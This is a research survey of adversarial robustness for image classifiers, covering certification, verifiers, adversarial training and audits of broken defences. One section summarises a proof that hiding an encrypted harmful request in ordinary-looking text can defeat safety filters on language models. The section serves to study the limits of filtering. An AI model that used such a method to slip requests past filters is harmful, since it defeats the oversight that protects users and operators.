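Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates a lower bound from a finite number of noisy copies. This puts a cap on the radius. Suppose all n copies come back as "cat". The true p might still be a little below 1, and the most the tester can claim with 99.9% confidence is that p is at least 0.001^(1/n), because a lower p would produce n cats in a row less than once in a thousand tries. The largest radius anyone can certify is therefore

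R_max = σ Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n))

With σ = 0.5, the cap is 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.23 for 1,000 and 1.91 for 100,000. It applies even to a classifier whose output no attack can change because it labels every input "cat".

More noise raises the cap on the certified radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier got 67% of unaltered pictures right and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.0, its certified accuracy was 12% at radius 3, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 44%. The base classifier also has to be trained on noisy pictures, because ordinary training doesn't include them.

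Certified accuracies have risen a good deal since then. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports 84.5%, 78.2% and 40.5% on CIFAR-10 at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, with a clean accuracy of 90.14%. On ImageNet, its method still trails pipelines built on diffusion models (a type of image generator), but runs 9 to 12 times faster. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at radius 1.5. The two papers compare their methods with different alternatives, so it isn't clear which method is ahead. On either dataset, certified accuracy is high for very small changes and drops quickly for larger ones.

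Certifying an answer takes much longer than producing one. With 100,000 noisy copies per picture, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for an ImageNet one, on a 2018 graphics card. An answer alone took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies. But the smoothed classifier abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of ordinary pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who can't force a wrong answer may still be able to force an abstention. Some versions need less computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes one that ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer, with 10,000 copies per picture.

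### Bound propagation and verifiers

Smoothing uses only the base classifier's outputs and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability, while verifiers analyze the network's internal calculations and are designed to prove robustness with certainty.

Interval bound propagation calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's output across all the inputs an attacker is permitted to use. Suppose a neuron computes y = 2a − b, where a can vary between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest a and largest b give the lowest possible y, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the largest a and smallest b give the highest, 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. These two calculations cover infinitely many possible attacks. The method repeats them for every neuron, using each layer's bounds to calculate the next, until it reaches the class scores. If the lower bound for the correct class is above the upper bound for every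 other class, no permitted input can change the model's answer.

Interval bounds can be too loose because they don't record how neurons depend on each other. Let y = 2a − b be the score for "cat" and a the score for "dog". Their ranges, [0.5, 1.1] and [0.4, 0.6], overlap, so interval bounds can't rule out "dog". Yet y is 0.5 only when a is 0.4, and then the "dog" score is 0.4 too. Keeping the formulas instead of the ranges shows that the difference between the scores is (2a − b) − a = a − b, which is never below 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so "cat" always scores higher.

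α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier at present, keeps formulas of this kind through the whole network. The difficulty is the ReLU, a function applied after most neurons that turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone. If a neuron's value can range from −1 to 2, the ReLU bends in the middle of that range, and a single linear formula no longer fits. The verifier encloses the bend between two straight lines. The upper line rises from 0 at one end of the range to 2 at the other, and the lower line passes through zero with a slope α anywhere between 0 and 1. The software then tunes the slopes across the network to get the tightest bounds it can.

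If the result is still inconclusive, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into two cases, with an undecided neuron negative in one and positive in the other, so that the ReLU is exactly straight in each. The β in the name refers to the technique that builds these conditions into the bounds. Twenty undecided neurons can produce about a million cases, and a real network may have thousands of such neurons. Verification is NP-complete (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*), so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

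An annual competition tests how far verification tools get in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

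Verification tools can now handle most small control networks. Three tools settled all 186 problems about ACAS Xu, a set of networks with 300 neurons each that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Some of these problems originally took days or never finished. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN also settled every problem about a group of networks for databases and video streaming, some of which had 37 million parameters, but none had more than 308 inputs that could vary, while images have thousands. On two CIFAR-100 image classifiers with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, it settled 160 of 200 problems. Its developers had proposed that set and left out the problems that a simpler method could prove. They also proposed two vision transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images. Because transformers are so hard to verify, they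 cut these down to at most 76,000 parameters, while large language models have billions.

Ordinary training produces networks whose bounds are too loose to prove much. Certified training therefore puts the bounds into the training loss. Adversarial training uses the worst attack it can find, which underestimates the worst case, while certified training uses a bound that overestimates it. The best recent methods mix the two. Ladner and colleagues list the results for six networks trained this way, with α,β-CROWN allowed 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test pictures per network:

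| Pictures and max-norm budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

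A timeout counts as a failure to certify, so the wide network at 2/255 may be the more robust of the pair but harder to verify. The timeouts alone took more than 800 hours. At 8/255, few runs timed out, but the network misclassifies more than two in five unaltered pictures, and few companies would ship a classifier with that error rate.

Kaulen and colleagues retuned four certified training methods with the same search procedure and found only marginal gains at larger perturbation budgets since the first of the methods appeared in 2018. At smaller budgets, progress had been greater than earlier papers suggested, especially in clean accuracy. Researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate CIFAR-10 images instead, the results were worse every time. Verifying the networks trained with one method at 2/255 took 1,311 hours,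 though a shorter time limit cut this to 208 and left the comparison unchanged.

A verifier is software, so a bug in it can produce a false proof. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such case and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Even a correct verifier usually assumes exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers, so a certificate with a very thin margin may not hold on the deployed hardware. In the longer term, the organisers aim to make verifiers output proofs that a separate program can check.

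### Theorems about what no classifier can do

Certified accuracy at 8/255 is low, possibly because the methods are weak. Several theorems suggest that part of the difficulty is unavoidable, but each assumes something about the data that may not be true of real images.

The best-known one concerns a trade-off with accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a dataset with one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and thousands of weak ones, each barely related to the label. Added together, the weak features predict the label almost perfectly. But a small change to each of them is enough to reverse what they indicate, while the strong feature is too large for the attacker to flip. If the strong feature is right with probability q, a classifier with an error rate of δ on unaltered data has a robust accuracy of at most

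δ × q / (1 − q)

If the strong feature matches the label with probability q = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate without an attack can be at most 19% accurate under attack (0.01 × 0.95/0.05). A classifier that ignores the weak features is 95% accurate with or without an attack. More data or a better algorithm would not raise the 19% limit.

The assumption is that accurate classification requires features that the attacker can reverse within the budget. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang et al., 2020) challenged this by measuring the distances between real pictures. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training pictures with different labels are 0.21 apart in the max norm, almost seven times the usual budget of 8/255, so some function labels all the training pictures correctly and robustly. The images therefore don't make the trade-off unavoidable, but this result doesn't show how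 to train a network that finds such a function and also works on new pictures. In many benchmark experiments, trained networks have lost clean accuracy as they became more robust.

A shortage of data may be one reason robust classifiers are hard to train. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) studies two classes that form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. At the noise levels considered, a single labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number of examples needed for a robust one grows roughly with √d, whatever the learning algorithm. This result depends on the shape of the data. The same paper shows that for a dataset of black-and-white pixels, a simple rounding step removes the gap. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al., 2019) then proved that in the Gaussian case the extra examples don't need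 labels, which makes the requirement much easier to meet.

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi et al., 2018) bases its argument on a fact about high-dimensional geometry. It treats every possible picture as a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. If the points that a classifier labels as something other than "cat" fill at least half the cube, then at most 0.7% of the cube's volume is more than an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the nearest such point, however many dimensions the cube has. That distance is small, since two random points in a 3,072-dimensional cube are typically about 23 apart. If real cat pictures were spread evenly through the cube, at least 99.3% of them would be either misclassified already or within distance 1 of an adversarial example.

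Real cat pictures are far from evenly spread through the cube, since almost every point in it looks like television static. The theorem accounts for this by multiplying the 0.7% by U, the highest density of cat pictures relative to an even spread. Once U passes about 145, the result exceeds 100% and the bound no longer rules anything out. For photographs, U is presumably vastly larger than that. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that the limit depends on the dataset, the attacker's strength and how distance is measured. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar et al., 2019) estimated the effect from real pictures and found that it explains only part of the vulnerability of the best defended networks. "Inevitable" is therefore too strong a word for natural images.

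Bubeck and Sellke (2021) looked at the size of the network instead. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, they considered a network with k parameters that fits n training examples with d inputs each, and proved that its steepness (the most its output can change per unit of change in the input) is at least about

√(n × d / k)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 values each, so n × d is about 154 million. Ignoring constants, a network with 1.5 million parameters would have a steepness of at least about 10, and getting that down to 1 would require a network about a hundred times larger. This plausibly explains why robust networks tend to be big. Size alone isn't enough, since ordinary large networks are easy to fool.

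The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise, that the network fits them more closely than the noise should allow, and that the inputs have a geometric property much like the one Shafahi and colleagues used. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops the last assumption and proves a bound of about √(n / k) for neural networks, without the factor d. For CIFAR-10, any network with more than 50,000 parameters satisfies this bound, and practically all networks are larger than that. So how large a network has to be depends on how much structure one believes real images have.

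### The limits of filtering language model prompts

Developers often use filters to catch dangerous requests to a language model and dangerous replies from it. The filters are usually smaller models, because running a second large one on every message would be expensive. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that filters can fail when they have less computing power than the model they protect.

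The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve quickly. The classic puzzle requires squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by some n. Starting from 2 with n = 77, ten squarings give the remainders 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, so the answer is 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, but somebody who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can replace that exponent with 4, its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, and calculate 2 to the fourth power, which is 16. When n is hundreds of digits long, finding its factors is believed to be infeasible, and so is speeding up the squarings by using more processors.

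In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to such a puzzle as the key. Good encryption looks random, so the attacker can use the encrypted request in place of the random choices among plausible next words that ordinary text involves. The resulting prompt reads like any other. The model works out which choices produced the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter with much less computing time than the model can't solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. In two further versions, the model shares a secret with the attacker or publishes an encryption key, and even a filter with far more computing time than the model fails.

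The assumptions matter more here than in any of the image theorems, because the proof constructs a model that decodes its prompts in a way no ordinary chatbot does. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, that any honest model can be replaced by a malicious one that defeats the filter, but the theorem "does not say that an arbitrary deployed LLM" is open to such an attack. The theorem also does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model.

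Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct is contrived, but argue that in cryptography, contrived weaknesses have often come before real ones. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which exploited a flaw that people had considered theoretical. This precedent supports caution, but not their broader conclusion that external filters can't make a language model safe. The theorem is most relevant to a company that filters a model it didn't train and has reason to distrust. For a developer filtering its own model, the theorem mainly rules out a general proof that a filter that uses little compute will always work.

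Ball and colleagues also proved a theorem about filtering replies. It assumes that harm is determined by something neither the model nor the filter can consult, such as the real-world consequences of following the advice. The theorem doesn't apply to replies that are easy to recognise as harmful, as Ball and colleagues note. It better fits a reply such as a business plan whose harm shows up only later. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) recasts the result in a general framework of security games.

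In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt (2026) tested filters with different amounts of computing power on a range of models in current use. The rate of harmful outputs fell as the filters got more computing power, then levelled off above zero. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem but doesn't confirm it, since an imperfect filter would also level off without any cryptography involved.

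### What a certificate leaves out

The most obvious gap is that the proofs don't cover changes outside the budget. Marinov and Fitzgerald give the example of a stop sign, which stays readable with stickers, in different lighting or from another camera angle, even though all of these changes exceed any plausible ℓ2 budget. Allowing every change doesn't work either, because an attacker could then repaint the sign as a different one, and no classifier should be expected to recognize the original.

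Some researchers set budgets for more realistic changes, such as the movement of a camera around a room in one set of problems described by Ladner and colleagues. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 cases, but the permitted movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Proofs about text are also limited. The competition's language problems use tiny classifiers that receive 30 numbers summarising a sentence, and the verifier checks a box of such numbers around each set of rephrasings. The proof doesn't cover the much larger model that turns the sentence into numbers, or a rephrasing whose numbers fall outside the box.

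Another approach lets the classifier decline to answer. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a 2020 defence by Goldwasser and colleagues that needs no distance budget. Given a new input, it searches for two classifiers that both fit the training data but disagree on that input, and abstains if it finds such a pair. If the true labelling rule is among the candidates, every answer the defence gives is correct. But nobody can run that search exactly for a large neural network, and with networks flexible enough to fit almost anything, such a pair would nearly always exist, so the defence would rarely answer.

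A certificate also guarantees only that a model's answer stays the same, so the answer can still be wrong. If the model mistakes a dog for a cat, a verifier may well prove that it will keep doing so under every permitted change. Certified accuracy describes a set of test pictures, so a company that wants a guarantee for each picture its customers upload has to run the certification on every one, with the computation described above.

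A certificate for a face recognition model doesn't cover the rest of the product, such as the software that crops and resizes the photograph before the model receives it. It also doesn't stop an attacker from holding up someone else's picture, which doesn't require altering any pixels, and it doesn't protect against theft of the model or leaks of its training data. For agents, some developers seek a different kind of guarantee by limiting what the software can do, whatever the model outputs.

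## Benchmark experiments on adversarially trained image classifiers

With certified training at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255, networks classify only about 57% of unaltered images correctly. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, gives no proof of robustness but scores much higher. The leading network on RobustBench classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack.

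### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. In 2017 Madry and colleagues proposed minimising the average of the largest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training image, y its label, δ the attacker's change to the image, θ the model's weights and J the loss. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss, and the developer chooses θ to minimize that maximum loss.

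For a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method solves the inner problem exactly. Suppose one pixel value averages 0.02 above the midpoint in cat pictures and 0.02 below it in dog pictures. An ordinary classifier gives this pixel some weight w, which adds 0.02w to the average margin in favour of the right answer. But at ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the attacker can subtract 0.031w from that margin. The pixel's net contribution is then negative, so adversarial training tends to push its weight to zero. Giving up many such weak clues costs some accuracy on unaltered pictures, as in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues.

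Deep networks have no exact formula for the most damaging change to an image, so the training software searches for a damaging change with projected gradient descent. In each training step, it takes a batch of perhaps 1,024 images, adds a random change within the budget to each and runs ten rounds of the attack with a step size of 2/255. It then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. Because the weights have changed, it has to attack the next batch from scratch.

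The attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training. If one run of the network on a batch counts as one unit, calculating gradients for a weight update takes about two more, so an ordinary training step takes three. Each round of the attack takes about two units, one to run the network and one to calculate gradients for the pixels, so ten rounds take 20. The training step itself brings the total to 23, nearly eight times ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) counted 27 units, or nine times ordinary training, for TRADES, a popular variant that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on the unaltered and attacked versions of a picture. With only three rounds, the basic method would take about three times as much computation as ordinary training. *Generalist++*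 (2025) used three rounds in its ImageNet experiments.

Training against an attack with only a single step is riskier. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that ImageNet classifiers trained this way resisted single-step attacks. Some did better on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones, because the attack used the correct label to calculate each change and the networks learned to recognise the label from the pattern of the change.

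### How much harder the attack becomes

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) used Auto-PGD, the main component of AutoAttack, to attack two versions of ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10. One had ordinary training, and the other was adversarially trained against changes of up to 8/255.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.36% | 84.59% |
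| 1/255 | 49.09% | 81.10% |
| 2/255 | 4.86% | 77.72% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.88% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.12% |
| 12/255 | not tested | 28.12% |
| 16/255 | not tested | 11.97% |

A change of one brightness step lowers the ordinary network's accuracy to 49%, while it takes eight steps to lower the adversarially trained network's accuracy that far. However, the adversarially trained network is almost ten points less accurate on unaltered images. Its protection fades gradually beyond the largest change used in training, and little is left at twice that size.

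### From 44% to 75% on CIFAR-10

Madry and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of about 44% under AutoAttack. In 2019 Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10's training set, and their network has a robust accuracy of 59.53% on RobustBench.

The next big gain came from pictures made by an image generator. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used 50 million of them to reach 70.69%. Changes to the network's architecture later that year added only 0.38 points.

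Extra pictures help so much because robustness carries over poorly from the training pictures to new ones. When Amini and colleagues attacked the network with the improved architecture, it classified 93.44% of the attacked training pictures correctly, but only 73.87% of the attacked test pictures. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' theorem that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one.

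In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper, Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same vision transformer for the same length of time on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. With real images alone, the model classified 56.85% of test images correctly under a 40-step attack. With nine synthetic images for every real one, that figure rose to 73.77%, and accuracy on unattacked images rose from 77% to 94%.

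Larger networks and longer training helped less. Wu and colleagues started from 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack and gained 0.9 points from a larger transformer and 1.2 points from training the original one three times as long. Training the larger transformer five times as long raised its accuracy under AutoAttack to 74.97%, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%. At their reported speed, that run would have taken about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, so a well-funded lab can easily afford adversarial training on images this small.

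Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% by balancing network size against the amount of data, with 500 million training samples for their largest network. They also found that earlier teams had used networks too big for their computing budgets. One of their own networks, with 79 million parameters, beat the 267-million-parameter network behind the 70.69% result by almost a percentage point with about the same training computation.

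Amini and colleagues set the current RobustBench record, 75.28%, by modifying that 73.71% network after training. Their method, MeanSparse, calculates the average value of each internal channel over the training images, then replaces any value close to its average with the average. This removes small variations that an attacker could use. The method takes one pass through the training data and barely affects clean accuracy.

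This last gain may be overstated. The replacement sets the gradient to zero for the values it changes, so it may partly hide the network's weakness from gradient attacks, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. They designed an adaptive attack to get around this and tried it on a ResNet-18. MeanSparse raised that network's accuracy by 2.3 points under a standard attack and by 2.0 points under the adaptive one. This is encouraging, but they report no such test on the record-holding network, where the whole gain is only 1.6 points.

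In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found no model on RobustBench newer than 2024. The benchmark's record may have stood for two years partly because researchers have stopped submitting models.

### Larger pictures

The usual perturbation budget on ImageNet is 4/255, half the budget for CIFAR-10, so scores on the two benchmarks aren't comparable. The top ImageNet model on RobustBench is again a MeanSparse network, with 62.12% robust accuracy and about 79% clean accuracy.

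Architecture has mattered more on ImageNet. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small changes, especially to the layers that first process the image, significantly affected robustness. The largest recent gain came from scale. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a very large vision transformer using more than a billion web images and reached 71.0% robust accuracy, with a clean accuracy of 83.9%. To keep the computation manageable, they did most of the training on images shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and used only two or three attack steps. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, a 2025 conference paper, reports 71.54% using synthetic images. Both results are about nine points above the RobustBench leader, so the leaderboard is no longer a good guide to the best published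 results on ImageNet.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

To find out how far scale could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data. They fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the kind that developers use to plan language models:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experimental results. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E stays the same. Even with perfect synthetic images, E limits robust accuracy to about 90%.

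They estimate that reaching human performance this way would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times more computation than their largest training run used, so both the compute estimate and the ceiling are extreme extrapolations. The estimate also assumes today's training methods, and a better method could change it completely.

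They then looked for a reason the ceiling might be real. Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label these attacked pictures, and the three people got about 64% right on average. Assuming people would label all the other pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 to be invalid because the attacked picture no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the labellers chose the same wrong answer as the network, so the attack had in effect changed what the picture showed.

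The close match between the human accuracy of 90.46% and the ceiling may be partly luck, since the human figure depends on three people who knew the project. The invalid pictures are more convincing evidence, because they show that 8/255 is too large a budget for some 32-by-32-pixel pictures and that a perfect score is the wrong target. But they account for little more than a quarter of the network's errors. Excluding them raises its robust accuracy only from 73.71% to 79.49%, while human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

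In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary large-scale training is enough to make models robust. They tested 36 vision models, most of them without adversarial training, on images altered with colour changes, geometric masks, pasted-in objects, blur and other methods. The alterations had no size limit and didn't use the models' internals. The average attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data. By their formula, going from 1.2 million pictures to 22 billion lowers the rate only from about 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points, but models with more data also tended to be larger, so the two effects are hard to separate. Careful data selection also seems to matter, since the best model, DINOv2-G, had an attack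 success rate of 10.3%, slightly lower than that of models trained on about 155 times as many pictures.

These tests are much milder than AutoAttack, which searches for the most damaging change to each image. The 10.3% result is therefore not evidence that DINOv2-G would resist an attacker with access to its gradients.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary network would have scored. Bunzel's VanillaBench, from July 2026, adds the comparison for 186 RobustBench models. It has several baselines, including the best ordinary model on public leaderboards, the median one, the best one available in the year the robust model appeared, and an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture. The average differences, in percentage points, are:

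| Benchmark and budget | Models | Against the best | Against the median | Against a matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 98 | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 norm 0.5 | 20 | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 38 | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 30 | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 |

The matched comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but many of the CIFAR matches are approximate because Bunzel could find no published clean accuracy for some of the large networks popular in this field and substituted related networks. Only 41 of the 96 matches in the main CIFAR-10 group are exact, and those alone give a similar gap of 7.92 points. On CIFAR-100, only 10 of 38 are exact, and counting only those reduces the gap from 17.47 to 13.96 points. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact, but Bunzel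 took some baselines from an older training recipe, and a newer one would probably make the gap larger.

The averages also include many old, weak models. Among the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models, the mean gap to the best ordinary model is 5.85 points, about half the gap for the whole group. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models still trail the best ordinary one by 13 points. A company choosing a model would care about the gap to the best ordinary model, because it has no reason to stick to a particular architecture.

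Small differences in accuracy can mean large differences in the number of errors. The RobustBench record-holder misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and the best ordinary network misclassifies 0.5%, so the robust network makes about 13 times as many errors on them.

### Attacks that the training didn't include

Robustness to one kind of change only partly carries over to others. The transformer that Wang and colleagues trained against max-norm changes on ImageNet scores 71.0% under that norm and 70.4% under the ℓ2 norm, but 46.7% under the ℓ1 norm, which lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. The ten RobustBench models that Talluri tested were also weakest under the ℓ1 norm. An ordinary network would presumably score close to zero under all three norms, so even 46.7% is a real gain.

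Results are similar for changes that people can see. Zimmerli and colleagues trained three ResNet-50 networks on photographs partly covered by semi-transparent geometric masks. The training made the networks robust to masks of new shapes but not to masks in new colours. Six people labelled the masked pictures with more than 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty. A developer could add the new colours to the training data, but an attacker could then choose others.

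An attacker may not need to start from a real photograph. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed a given class, such as a cat. They did this many times for each class in 18 CIFAR-10 networks, then measured the number of independent directions in which the resulting pictures varied. For an ordinary network, the number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so pictures that the network confidently classifies as cats exist almost everywhere in the space of possible images. It was about 250 for the most robust networks and about 10 for real photographs of one class.

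The more robust networks had consistently lower numbers, and random starting points were further from anything they would confidently classify as a cat. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that solving adversarial examples requires closing the remaining gap with human perception. The correlation makes this plausible but doesn't prove causation. There is stronger evidence for the practical finding that, even for the most robust networks, most of the pictures made this way still look like noise, though a few, mainly of horses, dogs and deer, are recognisable. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which covers 21 robust ImageNet classifiers, supports the view that a good robustness score doesn't mean a network sorts pictures as people do.

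### What a higher score means for a product

A gain on RobustBench is good evidence that small changes to a real picture will fool the model less often, even when the attacker has a copy of the model, which is a realistic threat for a company that publishes its weights. An attacker without a copy would usually do worse than the benchmark suggests. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 49% under Auto-PGD but 57% under Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs. The benchmark also counts any wrong answer as a success for the attacker, so someone who needs one particular wrong answer, for example to pass as another person, has a harder task than the one it measures.

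In other ways, the score overstates how hard a model is to attack. It is an average over pictures that the attacker didn't choose. Suppose someone has ten versions of a banned image to try on a filter with a robust accuracy of 75.28%. If each version were an independent draw, the chance that at least one could get through would be about 94%. The attacker can also crop the picture, cover part of it or exceed the perturbation budget, and the score gives little information about these attacks.

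Whether a robust model is worth using depends heavily on how common attacks are. If every attack on the best ordinary CIFAR-10 network succeeds, the RobustBench record-holder makes fewer total mistakes than that network only when attackers are behind more than about 7% of inputs. Few products are attacked nearly that often. This threshold treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about one input in 1,300.

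## What happened when published image defences were attacked again

Researchers have published hundreds of papers on defending image classifiers, and many of the defences looked as good as adversarial training in their inventors' own tests. Outside researchers have since designed an attack for each of some of these defences and compared the result with the original claim. A single attack that works within the stated limits refutes a claim, so these audits are some of the strongest evidence in the field.

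### Four audits

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten methods for detecting and rejecting altered images, taken from the first seven papers to propose them. Six did much worse than believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was there. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

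One of the ten defences gave a digit classifier an eleventh class, "adversarial". It caught 98.5% of the altered pictures when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker who treated the eleventh class as another answer to avoid succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested the nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof and had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker, and its attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. One of the six resized and padded each picture at random, and its designers had called an attack that averages over many random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and his co-authors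 ran that attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

Researchers began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Almost no defence papers included such tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether this had solved the problem by attacking thirteen recent defences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. They got around all thirteen, although most had already been tested with an adaptive attack. The researchers behind twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the results.

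Some of the original tests had stopped the attack too early. One defence combined several networks trained to disagree with each other, and its inventors reported 48.4% robust accuracy after ten attack steps. Tripling the step size lowered the accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack from new starting points and adding a different kind of attack lowered it to zero.

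The table gives CIFAR-10 results from the two later audits. The budget is about 8/255, except for the disagreeing networks, where it is 0.01.

| Defence | Auditors | Claimed robust accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50.0% | 0.16% |
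| Error-correcting codes | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | under 5% |
| Networks trained to disagree | Tramèr and colleagues | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Tramèr and colleagues | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | about 50% | 32% |
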